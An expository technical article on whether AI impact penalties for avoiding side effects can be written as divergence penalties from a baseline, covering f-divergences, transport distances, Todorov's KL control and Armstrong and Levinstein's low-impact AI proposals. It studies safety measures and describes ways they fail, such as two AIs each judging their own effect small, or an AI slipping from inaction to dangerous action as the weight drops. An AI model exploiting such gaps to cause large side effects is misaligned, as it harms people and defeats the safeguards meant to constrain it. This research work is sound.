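# Can impact penalties be written as divergence penalties from a baseline?

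## Two ways to keep an agent close to a baseline

An impact penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an artificial agent's reward when the agent changes the world, or its own options in the world, relative to a baseline. The baseline is often the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. AI safety researchers proposed such penalties to prevent side effects, which are damage an agent does while pursuing a goal because its reward does not account for the thing damaged. For example, if a robot's reward depends only on how fast it crosses a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path, the robot will knock over the vase.

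A divergence penalty also keeps an agent near a baseline, but here the baseline is a rule for choosing actions. The designer picks this reference rule and penalizes the agent for differences between its action probabilities and the rule's, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, defined below. Developers of language models use this penalty widely. They reward a model for answers that people like and penalize it for drifting from the model they started with.

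The two penalties look alike, which raises the question of whether an impact penalty can be rewritten as a divergence penalty. If it can, the impact weight λ, which multiplies the impact penalty, might correspond to a divergence budget, an upper limit on how far the agent's distribution may lie from the baseline. The question looks easier than it is because the word "divergence" is used loosely. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) use it for nearly any measure of how far the agent's world lies from the default one, including plain differences between lists of numbers that involve no probabilities.

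### The agent and the no-op

Work on both penalties describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state.

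Impact penalties also need a way for the agent to do nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) assumes a no-op action that has the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. This action can be used to define the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start (the inaction baseline), or if it had done nothing instead of its last action (the stepwise inaction baseline).

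Doing nothing is a conventional baseline, but sometimes a bad one. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) give the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. They regard designing safe baselines for tasks that need continuous control as an open problem.

### The two objectives

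With an impact penalty, the agent in Krakovna and colleagues' formulation receives at every step

r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ · d(sₜ₊₁ ; s′ₜ₊₁)

where r is the task reward, s′ is the baseline state, and d is the deviation measure, the function that says how far the actual state is from the baseline state. Lindner and colleagues use nearly the same formula and point out that it covers most proposals in the literature while letting one study the baseline, the deviation measure and λ as separate choices. Their case for penalizing change at all is that people have already arranged most environments to suit themselves. A penalty on large changes is then a crude stand-in for the long list of things a designer would want left alone, had anyone the patience to write it.

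With a divergence penalty, the agent maximizes

E[r] − β · D(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the baseline policy, D is some divergence, and β is a coefficient that plays the part λ played before. Na, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, write the objective for language models in this form, with D left open. In most earlier work D is KL. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the KL version back to control theory of the 2000s, from which researchers on language models later took it over.

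Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) write out the KL version for a general decision process in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*. In each state the agent visits, its penalty is β times the KL divergence between its action probabilities and the baseline policy's. They note that without discounting (γ = 1), these penalties sum to the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over entire trajectories.

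The probability of a trajectory is the product, over all steps, of the policy's probability of the action and the environment's probability of the next state. When we divide this by the same product for the baseline policy, the environment's factors cancel, and taking the logarithm turns the remaining ratios of action probabilities into a sum. So the transition function affects the KL penalty only through which states the agent goes on to visit, and it has no effect on the penalty for a single decision. If the policy and the baseline policy keep their probabilities, adding or removing a vase in the robot's path leaves the KL penalty the same, whereas an impact penalty is designed to change in just that case.

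The baselines also tend to differ. In language-model training, the baseline policy is a model that already answers questions tolerably well, so an agent that stays close to it is still useful. In the side-effects literature, the baseline is usually doing nothing, so an agent that stays at the baseline fails at its task, and the reward has to give it a reason to act. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the related observation that the side-effects baseline is a reference point for measuring impact, never a standard of performance.

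### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Suppose a delivery robot parks each night in bay A or bay B. The baseline policy chooses each bay with probability 0.5, and the trained policy chooses A with probability 0.9. How far apart are the two policies?

An f-divergence answers from the ratios of the probabilities alone. Write p for the agent's probability of an outcome and q for the baseline's. Take the ratio p/q for each outcome, put it through a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and average the results using the baseline's probabilities:

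D(P ‖ Q) = Σ q · f(p/q)

The choice of f determines the divergence. With f(t) = t log t, it is the KL divergence, the expected log-ratio of the two probabilities. For the robot, this is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats, where nats are the unit for natural logarithms. Swapping the baseline and the trained policy gives about 0.51 nats, so the order of the two distributions matters. With f(t) = (t − 1)², the divergence is chi-squared, here 0.64. With f(t) = ½|t − 1|, it is total variation, here 0.4, which is the amount of probability that has moved from one bay to the other.

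*Distributionally Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Large State Spaces* (Ramesh, Sessa and colleagues, 2023) includes the ½ in total variation, but *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) leaves it out, which doubles every value. The values below include the ½, so total variation runs from 0 to 1.

If the baseline policy never parks in bay B and the agent sometimes does, the ratio p/q has a zero denominator, so the KL and chi-squared divergences are both infinite, however rarely the agent parks there. The problem is worst when the baseline always takes the no-op, because any policy that ever acts is then infinitely far from it.

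A transport distance (also called Wasserstein or earth mover's distance) needs an extra input, a measure of how far apart each pair of outcomes is. Multiply each amount of probability moved by how far it moves, and the transport distance is the smallest total that turns one distribution into the other. If the bays are 3 metres apart and the measure is distance in metres, moving 0.4 of the probability between them gives a transport distance of 1.2 metres. If the bays are 30 metres apart, it is 12 metres. The KL divergence is 0.37 nats in both cases.

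An integral probability metric compares two distributions using a set of test functions, each of which assigns a number to every outcome. It is the largest difference between any test function's expected values under the two distributions. One possible set contains every function whose value changes by at most 1 per metre, including "distance from bay B". The expected distance from bay B is 2.7 metres under the trained policy and 1.5 under the baseline. The difference of 1.2 is the largest for this set, and it equals the transport distance. A theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein shows that this metric always equals the transport distance when the cost obeys the ordinary rules of a distance. If the set contains every function with values between 0 and 1, the largest difference is 0.4, which is total variation. If it contains only "number of bays the robot fills", the difference is 0, because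 the robot always fills exactly one.

All of these distances work on distributions over anything, including actions, states and trajectories. Another common distribution in reinforcement learning is the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state-action pair. For example, a robot that drives from A to B at the first step and then stays there has, with γ = 0.9, an occupancy of 0.1 on "driving, in A" and 0.9 on "staying, in B". Any of the distances above can be used to compare the occupancy measures of two policies.

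The parking example also shows that the two objectives treat randomization differently. An impact penalty with a fixed baseline state assigns a penalty to each state, and the expected penalty is the average of these. If the robot tosses a coin between two bays, its expected penalty is halfway between theirs, so an impact penalty of this form gives it no reason to randomize. A KL penalty favors randomizing in the same proportions as the baseline. Against a baseline policy that chooses each bay with equal probability, always parking in A gives a penalty of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, as does always parking in B, while tossing a coin between them gives a penalty of zero.

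### Total variation is the only overlap

Total variation is both an f-divergence and an integral probability metric. Sriperumbudur and colleagues proved that only total variation and its multiples are both, apart from degenerate cases. In one degenerate case, every test function is constant, so the distance between any two distributions is zero. In another, the set of test functions contains all measurable functions, so the distance is zero between identical distributions and infinite between all others.

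The proof uses symmetry and the triangle inequality. An integral probability metric is a largest difference between expected values, so swapping the two distributions doesn't change it, and the distance between them is never more than the sum of their distances to a third distribution. An f-divergence that equals such a metric must have both properties. Chi-squared doesn't have both, and neither does KL, which for the parking robot is 0.37 in one direction and 0.51 in the other. An f-divergence has both only if f consists of two straight lines that meet at t = 1. It is then a multiple of total variation if the slopes differ, and zero everywhere if they are equal.

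*Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (Agrawal and Horel, 2020) restates the result and adds that the transport distance equals total variation when the distance between any two distinct outcomes is exactly 1. The two families therefore overlap when all outcomes are equally far apart, so the distances between them do not depend on what the outcomes are.

Whether an impact penalty is a divergence therefore depends on the kind of divergence. Impact penalties are meant to count a smashed vase as worse than a displaced pebble. Such a penalty can be a transport distance whose cost function encodes this difference, but it cannot in general be KL or any other f-divergence. Proving that a penalty is a transport distance does not show that it is an f-divergence.

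The theorem only concerns equality over all pairs of distributions, while a designer usually compares a limited set of policies with one baseline. On a limited set, two measures can rank policies in the same order without being equal. With two bays 3 metres apart and a 50–50 baseline, both the KL divergence and the transport distance grow as the robot's choice moves away from an even split, so a limit of 1.2 metres and a limit of 0.37 nats permit the same policies. Adding a third bay breaks this match. Suppose bay C is much farther from A than B is, and the baseline policy uses B and C equally often. Moving some probability from A to C then gives the same KL divergence as moving the same amount from A to B, but a much larger transport distance.

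By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence is at least twice the square of the total variation. Total variation in turn limits how much the expected value of any quantity between 0 and 1 can change. A KL budget of 0.02 nats therefore guarantees that the probability of any event, such as the vase breaking, rises by at most 0.1 over its probability under the baseline. This limit is the same for the vase and the pebble. A small total variation does not guarantee a small KL divergence, since a policy can be very near the baseline in total variation and infinitely far from it in KL.

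### Four questions for any penalty

Since a yes or no will not do, it helps to break "is it a divergence?" into parts that have definite answers.

1. Does the comparison run over actions, states, trajectories or values?
2. Is the penalty zero only at the baseline?
3. Does it depend on what the states are, or only on their probabilities?
4. What are the units of its weight?

The distributions needed to write a penalty as a divergence depend on what the penalty compares. The KL penalty of Brown and colleagues compares actions and, without discounting, trajectories. Krakovna and colleagues compare states. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced attainable utility preservation, which compares values, meaning how well the agent could pursue each of several auxiliary reward functions. These functions serve only to measure changes in what the agent could achieve.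 The most reward it could collect under one of them is its attainable utility. A list of attainable utilities is not a probability distribution, so writing this penalty as a divergence requires constructing distributions first.

Whether the penalty is zero only at the baseline is largely a matter of definition. KL, chi-squared and total variation are zero only when the two distributions are identical. An integral probability metric may be zero between different distributions, as in the earlier count of filled bays, which is why Sriperumbudur and colleagues call it a pseudometric. Many impact penalties can also be zero away from the baseline, some by design. Relative reachability, for instance, penalizes only lost options, so it is zero at any state from which the agent can reach everything at least as easily as from the baseline state.

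One can test whether a penalty depends on what the states are by swapping their labels. If "vase broken" and "pebble moved" trade places in both distributions, every f-divergence keeps its value. Na and colleagues give an example from language models. Asked what is in a picture of a small cat, a reference model puts most of its probability on "cat", while one trained model puts most on "kitten" and another on "table". KL is infinite for both trained models, and Jensen–Shannon, another f-divergence, places them equally far from the reference. A transport distance based on how much words differ in meaning places the "kitten" model closer.

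They then trained models with a smoothed transport distance in place of KL, and report better results than with KL or other f-divergences. These results are about answer quality, so they are not evidence about side effects. They do show that a penalty that depends on what the outcomes are can be practical for language models, where the possible outcomes are tens of thousands of tokens. Someone still has to specify the transport costs between outcomes, and for a vase and a pebble, specifying them is most of the original problem.

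The correspondence between weight and budget depends on their units. The KL coefficient β is in reward per nat. The impact weight λ is in reward per unit of deviation, which may be measured in metres, lost states or attainable utility. If the deviation is a pure ratio, λ is an amount of reward. Turner and colleagues offer a looser reading, in which λ expresses how strongly the designer fears that the task reward might be misspecified. That reading is a sensible guide to choosing λ, but it does not give λ a unit.

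A budget has the same units as the divergence. Ramesh and colleagues use one in a different problem, where they admit every environment model within a fixed radius of a reference model. Two examples from Krakovna and colleagues show the practical difference between a weight and a budget. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, which is irreversible, so a hard rule against making the starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette whatever its reward. With a weight, a large reward for the omelette can outweigh the damage to the eggs, while the gain from a slightly shorter walk still doesn't outweigh the damage of breaking a vase. Converting a weight into a budget requires working out which policy the agent adopts at that weight and measuring that policy's distance from the baseline. If the task rewards change, the same weight will generally lead to a different distance.

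### A room with one decision

We can work through every penalty by hand in a small invented room. The agent acts once. It can do nothing, take a route that shifts a pebble, or take a slightly better route that breaks a vase. There are two auxiliary reward functions and no discounting.

| Action | Task reward | Attainable utility, first auxiliary | Attainable utility, second auxiliary | Probability under the smoothed baseline policy |
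|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Pebble route | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Vase route | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

The first auxiliary reward function could represent a task that needs the vase intact. The agent could collect 0.8 from it after doing nothing or shifting the pebble, but 0 after breaking the vase. The second could represent a task that is easier with the pebble where it started. The agent could collect 0.5 from it after doing nothing or breaking the vase, but 0.46 after shifting the pebble.

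Without a penalty, the agent breaks the vase, because that route earns 1 and the pebble route earns 0.9. Most people would want it to give up the extra 0.1 and take the pebble route. A penalty can fail here by being too weak to move the agent off the vase route, or so heavy that the agent stays where it is and earns nothing.

The last column is used to compute the divergences. Every other policy would have an infinite KL divergence from a baseline policy that always did nothing, so the smoothed baseline policy gives each route a probability of 0.01. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* similarly assumes that the base language model gives every possible output a nonzero probability. The two routes get the same probability because the baseline represents doing nothing, which is no basis for favouring either route.

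## KL control, where departing from the world's natural course is the cost

The KL penalties described so far compare action probabilities, so they take no account of a vase in the robot's path. Control theory also has a KL penalty that compares what happens in the world. Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006) penalizes a controller for moving the probabilities of the next state away from what they would have been without control. In these problems, the penalty for changing the world is exactly a KL divergence. Todorov wanted control problems that a computer could solve quickly, and side effects play no part in his argument.

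### Paying for changed odds

An ordinary agent picks an action, and the environment then determines the probabilities of the next state. Todorov's controller picks those probabilities itself. Write p(x′|x) for the passive dynamics, meaning the probability of each next state x′ after state x when there is no control. Write u(x′|x) for the probability the controller picks. In the version that Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, gives, one step costs

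q(x) + KL(u(·|x) ‖ p(·|x))

where the state cost q(x) expresses how undesirable state x is. It plays the part of the task reward with the sign reversed, and the controller minimizes the expected total cost until it reaches a goal state.

*A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) describes the passive dynamics as the system's behavior when the controller does nothing. On this reading, the passive dynamics are a stepwise inaction baseline, because each comparison starts from the current state.

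In 2006 Todorov explained the KL term as a payment. Before each step, the controller sets a price of ln(u/p) for every possible next state, and it then pays the price of the state that occurs. The price is positive for states the controller has made more likely and negative for states it has made less likely. If a state with a negative price occurs, the controller collects that amount instead of paying. The KL divergence is the expected payment.

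His 2009 example is a coin that is fair when left alone. Heads has a cost of 1 and tails has a cost of 0. The controller could make tails certain, but the KL cost would be ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, more than the expected cost of 0.5 from leaving the coin alone. The best choice is to lower the probability of heads to 0.27, which gives an expected state cost of 0.27 and a KL cost of 0.11, for a total of 0.38.

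### The solution

Let v(x) be the lowest expected total cost from state x onwards. It equals the cost of the present step plus the expected v of the next state, with u chosen as well as possible:

v(x) = q(x) + min over u of Σ u(x′|x) · [ln(u(x′|x)/p(x′|x)) + v(x′)]

A change of variable gives this minimum directly, whereas most control problems require trying every action. Todorov calls z(x) = exp(−v(x)) the desirability of a state, since it is large where future costs are small. Because v(x′) = −ln z(x′), the bracket becomes a single logarithm, ln(u/(p·z)).

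The sum now looks like a KL divergence between u and p·z, except that the values of p·z do not add up to 1. Let G(x) = Σ p(x′|x) · z(x′) be what they do add up to. Dividing p·z by G(x) gives a proper distribution, and the sum becomes

−ln G(x) + KL(u ‖ p·z/G(x))

Only the KL term depends on u, and its minimum is zero, which it reaches when the two distributions are equal. So the optimal controlled dynamics are

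u*(x′|x) = p(x′|x) · z(x′) / G(x)

These are the passive dynamics reweighted by the desirability of each next state. Putting u* back into the equation for v leaves v(x) = q(x) − ln G(x), or equivalently

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) · Σ p(x′|x) · z(x′)

This equation is linear in z, so standard methods for linear equations solve it. Discounting puts an exponent on z(x′), which makes the equation nonlinear.

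The linear equation can also be solved by averaging over paths, since the desirability of a state is the average of exp(−total state cost) over the paths the system takes from there with no control. A learner can therefore estimate the best way to intervene by observing the uncontrolled system. Nishi, James and colleagues (2017) used this property in *Actor-Critic for Linearly-Solvable Continuous MDP with Partially Known Dynamics* to train a controller for merging onto a freeway. The controller learned from passive data and a model of how the controls affect the car, and merged successfully more than 90% of the time on real traffic data.

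Few agents can pick any next-state distribution they like. A robot, for example, is limited to those its actions can produce. According to *Reinforcement Learning, Optimal Control, and Bayesian Filtering in Data Assimilation* (2026), the best distribution over paths that the available policies can produce is then the one with the smallest KL divergence from the ideal solution.

### Noise and effort

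In continuous systems, this KL cost is a familiar quantity. For example, suppose a boat's engine pushes it along a line while gusts push it at random. With the engine off, the boat's position changes over a short time h by a drift plus random noise of variance h·σ²·b², where σ is the strength of the gusts and b is how far a unit push moves the boat. If the engine pushes with force u, the average position shifts by a further h·b·u, and the variance stays the same.

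The KL divergence between two normal distributions with equal variance is the squared difference of their means divided by twice the variance. Here that gives

(h·b·u)² / (2·h·σ²·b²) = h · u²/(2σ²)

The KL penalty per unit of time is therefore the squared control effort divided by twice the noise variance (2σ²), as Todorov showed. Engineers had long penalized squared effort as a measure of energy use. By this identity, their penalty is already a KL penalty, and dividing by 2σ² converts squared effort to nats.

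The factor b cancels because it scales the effects of both the gusts and the engine, so a boat that responds twice as strongly to its engine also responds twice as strongly to the wind. Todorov needs this condition but regards it as a significant limitation, because it excludes disturbances that the controls could not have produced.

Effort is a flawed measure of impact because nudging a vase off a shelf may take no more effort than nudging a pebble. If the noise is equally strong in both cases, the KL cost is the same.

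### Outcomes that could not happen by themselves

The passive dynamics also limit what the controller can do. If p(x′|x) is zero, u(x′|x) must be zero too, because any positive probability would make the KL divergence infinite. Todorov welcomes this rule because it stops the controller from jumping straight to a goal or making physically impossible moves. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) state in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* that, as a result, anything the controller can accomplish could also happen by chance, however small the chance.

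In a deterministic world, the passive dynamics allow exactly one next state, so any control that changes the next state gets an infinite penalty. If the vase is certain to stay on its shelf when the agent does nothing, then breaking it gets the same infinite penalty as shifting the pebble or crossing the room. Nishi and colleagues note that a system that is deterministic under its passive dynamics stays deterministic under control, but add that most robots have enough noise for the condition not to matter.

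A little noise makes the penalty finite, but it can still be prohibitively large. A push of strength 1 for one unit of time incurs a penalty of 0.5 nats when σ = 1 and 50 nats when σ = 0.1. Stein, Datar and Ay (2026) proved in *Well-Posed KL-Regularized Control via Wasserstein and Kalman-Wasserstein KL Divergences* that, for linear systems, the optimal control shrinks to zero as the noise vanishes, provided the uncontrolled system does not grow too quickly. When they simulated a simple moving vehicle, the KL-penalized controller intervened more weakly as they reduced the noise, and the vehicle oscillated widely.

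They propose two replacements for KL. One is half the squared distance by which the control shifts the average next state, regardless of the noise. The other, for normal distributions with equal variance, is the ordinary KL divergence after adding a fixed amount of extra noise to both distributions. The added noise serves the same purpose as the smoothed baseline policy in the room with the vase. Like a transport cost, the squared distance requires the designer to supply a measure of how far apart states are.

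Some divergences based on probabilities alone also stay finite as the noise vanishes. Stein and colleagues name total variation and Jensen–Shannon among them, but point out that the optimal control then has no closed formula. In a deterministic world, total variation also assigns the same penalty, 1, to breaking the vase and shifting the pebble. Dvijotham and Todorov extended the theory to Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL. Some members of this family stay finite when the controller adds an outcome that the passive dynamics rule out, as long as the two distributions still share an outcome. If an intervention replaces the only passive outcome with a different one, the distributions share no outcome and the penalty is still infinite.

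Researchers can also avoid infinite costs by choosing different passive dynamics. In discrete problems, Todorov usually uses a random walk. In one of his grid worlds, an agent in an open square can move to any of eight neighbours or stay put, each with probability 1/9. Choosing any one of these options with certainty has a KL cost of ln 9 ≈ 2.2 nats, so deliberately staying put departs from the baseline as much as any deliberate move.

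### The price of an unlikely outcome

Suppose a vase can break by itself and a pebble can move by itself, each with probability 0.01 in the next minute under the passive dynamics. Making either event certain has a KL cost of ln(1/0.01) = ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats. The cost is the same for both because it depends only on the event's probability under the passive dynamics.

A catastrophic step also need not have a high KL cost. Todorov showed that the KL cost of a step never exceeds the negative logarithm of the smallest nonzero passive probability. If every possible next state has a passive probability of at least 0.01, a step's KL cost is at most about 4.6 nats, however much damage the step does.

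The penalty also depends on probability in a way that has little to do with damage. Breaking a vase that would fall by itself once in a million minutes incurs a penalty of 13.8 nats, three times the penalty for the vase above, although the agent adds almost the same expected damage. Preventing likely events is also heavily penalized. Stopping something that has a 0.99 chance of happening, even a fire, incurs a penalty of 4.6 nats if the agent stops it for certain.

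A KL penalty also increases with the precision of an outcome. Suppose a pebble has a 0.01 probability of moving by itself and, if it moves, is equally likely to end up in any of 100 spots. The passive probability that it ends up in one chosen spot is 0.0001, so putting it there incurs a penalty of 9.2 nats. Breaking the vase and letting the pieces land as they would have anyway incurs a penalty of only 4.6 nats. A KL penalty can therefore be twice as large for a careful, harmless act as for a careless, harmful one.

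Todorov counts this in the method's favour because it makes the controller prefer tasks that tolerate error. In his shortest-path example, the KL penalty is zero at a junction where every route is equally good, and 0.6 nats at one where the controller has to make a particular move more likely. That preference is sensible for controlling a noisy machine, but an impact penalty has a different purpose.

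### Fitting the baseline to the penalty

KL can distinguish the vase from the pebble if the passive dynamics encode the distinction. Todorov shows how to start from an ordinary decision process, with a cost for each action, and solve for a state cost q and passive dynamics p that reproduce those costs. Each action gives one equation, q(x) + KL = cost, which is linear in q and the logarithms of p. An exact solution exists under mild conditions, including that there are no more possible actions than possible next states.

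He tested the method on a machine that wears out unless its owner pays for repairs. The resulting policy did 0.9% worse than the optimal one, while a random policy did 64% worse. The machine has a clear no-op, spending nothing on repairs, but the passive dynamics that solve the equations may differ from the dynamics under that no-op.

Dvijotham and Todorov's closed-form answer for deterministic worlds is to make the passive probability of each reachable state proportional to exp(−cost) of the action that leads there. For example, an invented impact penalty might be 0 for doing nothing, 1 for shifting the pebble and 5 for breaking the vase, with one nat worth one unit of reward. The exponentials are 1, 0.368 and 0.0067. Dividing by their sum, 1.375, gives passive probabilities of 0.728, 0.268 and 0.005. The KL cost of always taking one of these actions is then 0.32, 1.32 or 5.32 nats, which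 is the original penalty plus a constant 0.32.

So this impact penalty can be written as a KL divergence, but the baseline moves the pebble more than a quarter of the time, so it no longer describes what happens when the agent does nothing. Constructing the baseline also requires already knowing the damage each action does, so the KL form adds no information about impact. The match also holds only for an agent that always takes the same action. If the agent randomizes, the KL divergence equals its expected penalty plus 0.32, minus the entropy of its choice, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are.

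In this construction, the impact weight λ changes the baseline itself. Doubling λ doubles the penalties to 2 and 10, which lowers the baseline probability of breaking the vase from about 0.5% to 0.004%. A smaller divergence budget would instead tighten the limit around a fixed baseline.

### Answers to the four questions

KL control compares distributions over next states, and summing over the steps compares distributions over whole paths. An action that doesn't change the next-state distribution incurs no penalty, though the policy penalty of Brown and colleagues can still penalize it. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, 2025) penalizes departures in both the policy and the transitions in one objective, with a separate weight for each. However, its altered transitions express optimism or pessimism about the world rather than changes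 the controller causes.

The penalty is zero only if the next-state probabilities match the passive ones in every state the controller visits. It applies even to changes that improve things. Unlocking a door incurs the same penalty as locking one if both are equally unlikely to happen by themselves. The penalty depends only on the probabilities, so what the states are matters only insofar as the designer has built it into the passive dynamics.

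Todorov gives the KL term, which is measured in nats, a weight of 1, so the state cost must be in nats too. *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2014) instead multiplies the state cost by a constant α, which gives the same controller as a KL coefficient β of 1/α.

For the boat, a penalty weight and a budget both convert exactly from squared effort to KL. Suppose a designer subtracts one unit of reward per unit of squared effort, and σ is 0.5. One nat corresponds to 2σ² = 0.5 units of squared effort, so this is a KL penalty with β = 0.5 reward per nat. A budget of 2 nats for a whole trip allows an expected total squared effort of 1. If the wind drops to half its strength, the same budget allows only a quarter of that.

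The designer can't tell from either conversion which budget matches which penalty, because how hard the boat pushes also depends on what it gains by pushing. Bhole and colleagues describe the same problem in robust control, where a designer guards against errors in a model. A designer who fixes a KL limit there must solve an optimization problem to find the matching multiplier, while risk-sensitive control avoids that step by fixing the multiplier in advance.

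## Comparing the world with the AI switched on and switched off

Todorov compared one step of a controlled system with one step of the same system left alone. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, extend that comparison to an entire AI and all of the future. They define impact as the difference between two probability distributions over worlds, one given that the AI was switched on and one given that it was not. They hoped to make a very powerful AI safe even if its goal was badly chosen, so that an AI told to make paperclips would make a few more paperclips and otherwise leave the world alone.

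Their objective is U = u − λR, where u is the task reward, R is the impact penalty, and λ is the penalty's weight. They want u to have an upper limit that the AI can easily get close to, so that it can never gain enough reward to justify an enormous penalty.

To give "switched off" a definite meaning, the designers send the activation signal through a noisy medium, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal arrives, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. P(world | ¬X) is well defined even when ¬X is very unlikely, so the AI can still be almost certain to run. P(world | ¬X) is an inaction baseline, but it is a distribution instead of a single state, and the AI estimates it itself.

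The baseline can still be bad, because people will probably try again if the signal fails. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article in an online encyclopedia, describes two AIs that share a task, each ready to take over if the other fails. Each one calculates that the world would be much the same without it, although together they change a great deal. The two distributions are close in this case, so a different divergence would not help.

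### Why worlds have to be grouped

A full description of a world includes whether the AI was on, so no world has positive probability under both X and ¬X. The KL divergence between the two distributions is therefore infinite and the total variation is 1, whatever the AI does. Armstrong and Levinstein reject KL for this reason. They suggest that a bounded measure from another family, the Bregman divergences, might work, but leave the question open.

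The simplest Bregman divergence, the sum of the squared differences in probability, doesn't look promising. If the distributions share no outcomes, it reduces to Σp² + Σq², which depends only on how concentrated each distribution is. So a future certain to be full of paperclips would get the same penalty as one certain to be full of gardens.

Their main remedy is coarse-graining. The designers choose a very large number of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds belong to the same cell if every variable has the same value in both. The AI's own electricity use can't be on the list, because it would reveal whether the AI was on, but a whole county's electricity use could be. If every cell is possible whether the AI is on or off, the ratios and KL are finite again. Smoothing the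 baseline policy had the same effect in the example of the room with the vase.

### The largest change in any cell

The first penalty is the largest change in the probability of any one cell V:

R = max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

This is a sup-norm distance. It is also an integral probability metric whose test functions each equal 1 on one cell and 0 on the others. It equals total variation when there are two or three cells, but it can be smaller when there are more, so by the theorem of Sriperumbudur and colleagues it is not an f-divergence.

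The gap matters when there are many cells. Suppose that a million cells are equally likely with the AI off, and that turning it on rules out half of them and leaves the rest equally likely. Total variation is 0.5 and the KL divergence is 0.69 nats, but each cell's probability changes by only one in a million. In general, R can't exceed the largest probability of any cell, with the AI on or off. Armstrong and Levinstein expect more cells than there are particles in the reachable universe, so an AI could transform the world with almost no penalty if the probability were still spread over many cells.

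An earlier version, in Armstrong's (2012) LessWrong post *The mathematics of reduced impact*, avoids this by adding up the changes over all cells instead of taking the largest. That sum is twice the total variation, so this impact penalty is an f-divergence without any rewriting. It also fits an aim he explained in the comments, that one variable far out of line should count as heavily as all of them being out of line. For example, if the AI is certain to fill the upper atmosphere with metal that would otherwise not be there, total variation is 1 even if every other variable stays the same.

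In the room with the vase, the two versions agree once the 2012 sum is halved to give total variation. Suppose the variables record both the vase and the pebble, and nothing moves when the AI is off. Then always taking the pebble route and always taking the vase route each have a penalty of 1. The agent's totals are 0.9 − λ for the pebble route, 1 − λ for the vase route and 0 for doing nothing. It breaks the vase if λ is below 1 and does nothing if λ is above 1, but it doesn't take the pebble route at any value of λ.

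Armstrong and Levinstein warn of a similar problem. If a designer starts with a very large λ and lowers it until the AI does something useful, the AI could go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous, with little or no safe range in between. In the room example, this jump happens at λ = 1.

### The largest change in expected utility

The second penalty uses a large set 𝒰 of utility functions and a large set ℱ of facts that could hold whether or not the AI was on:

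R = max over u′ in 𝒰 and S ⊂ ℱ of |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|

With no facts given, this is an integral probability metric whose test functions are the utility functions. It can tell the vase from the pebble if the utility functions can. Take the two auxiliary reward functions in the room, and treat their attainable utilities as the utilities of the resulting worlds. The pebble route changes them by 0 and 0.04, so its penalty is 0.04. The vase route changes them by 0.8 and 0, so its penalty is 0.8. The agent now takes the pebble route for any λ between about 0.13 and 22.5. (Attainable utility preservation averages over its auxiliary goals instead of taking the worst one.)

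The penalty therefore depends mostly on the choice of 𝒰. Armstrong and Levinstein want 𝒰 to include functions for more or less everything people might care about, plus others to fill gaps, and suggest that an AI could select it. They exclude functions that depend directly on X. Otherwise 𝒰 could contain a function equal to 1 if the AI was on and 0 if it wasn't, which would make the penalty at least 1 for every policy. The designer also has to put the functions on a common scale, because multiplying a utility function by ten multiplies its contribution to R by ten without changing the preferences it represents.

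The facts cause more trouble because, if ℱ is rich enough, conditioning on them removes the ignorance that was supposed to keep accidental effects small. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, and partly for that reason votes for Alice, who wins. They say this should count as low impact, because many other small things could have tipped such a close election, so they look for measures that count only changes predictable in advance. But suppose S contains the facts that all the other votes are tied and that this voter backs Alice after eating apricots. Given S, the AI's presence decides the election, and the maximum over S picks out such cases.

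Conditioning also changes the classification. For each S, the formula is an integral probability metric between two conditional distributions. The maximum of these metrics over S is generally not an integral probability metric between the two original distributions.

### How much evidence would give the AI away

The third idea is that an AI has low impact if nobody could later tell whether it had run. Suppose a certain Londoner may or may not have existed in the 19th century. If no evidence today favours either answer, that person's influence is no longer detectable. To make this precise, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an ideal reasoner who receives a random share ρ of all the data about the world at some later time, perhaps 50 years on. R is the smallest share at which the expected ratio between the data's probabilities with the AI on and with it off, taken either way round, exceeds 10.

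As written, R is large when the AI is hard to detect, so subtracting it would reward the AI for leaving traces. The penalty must instead fall as ρ rises, as 1 − ρ does.

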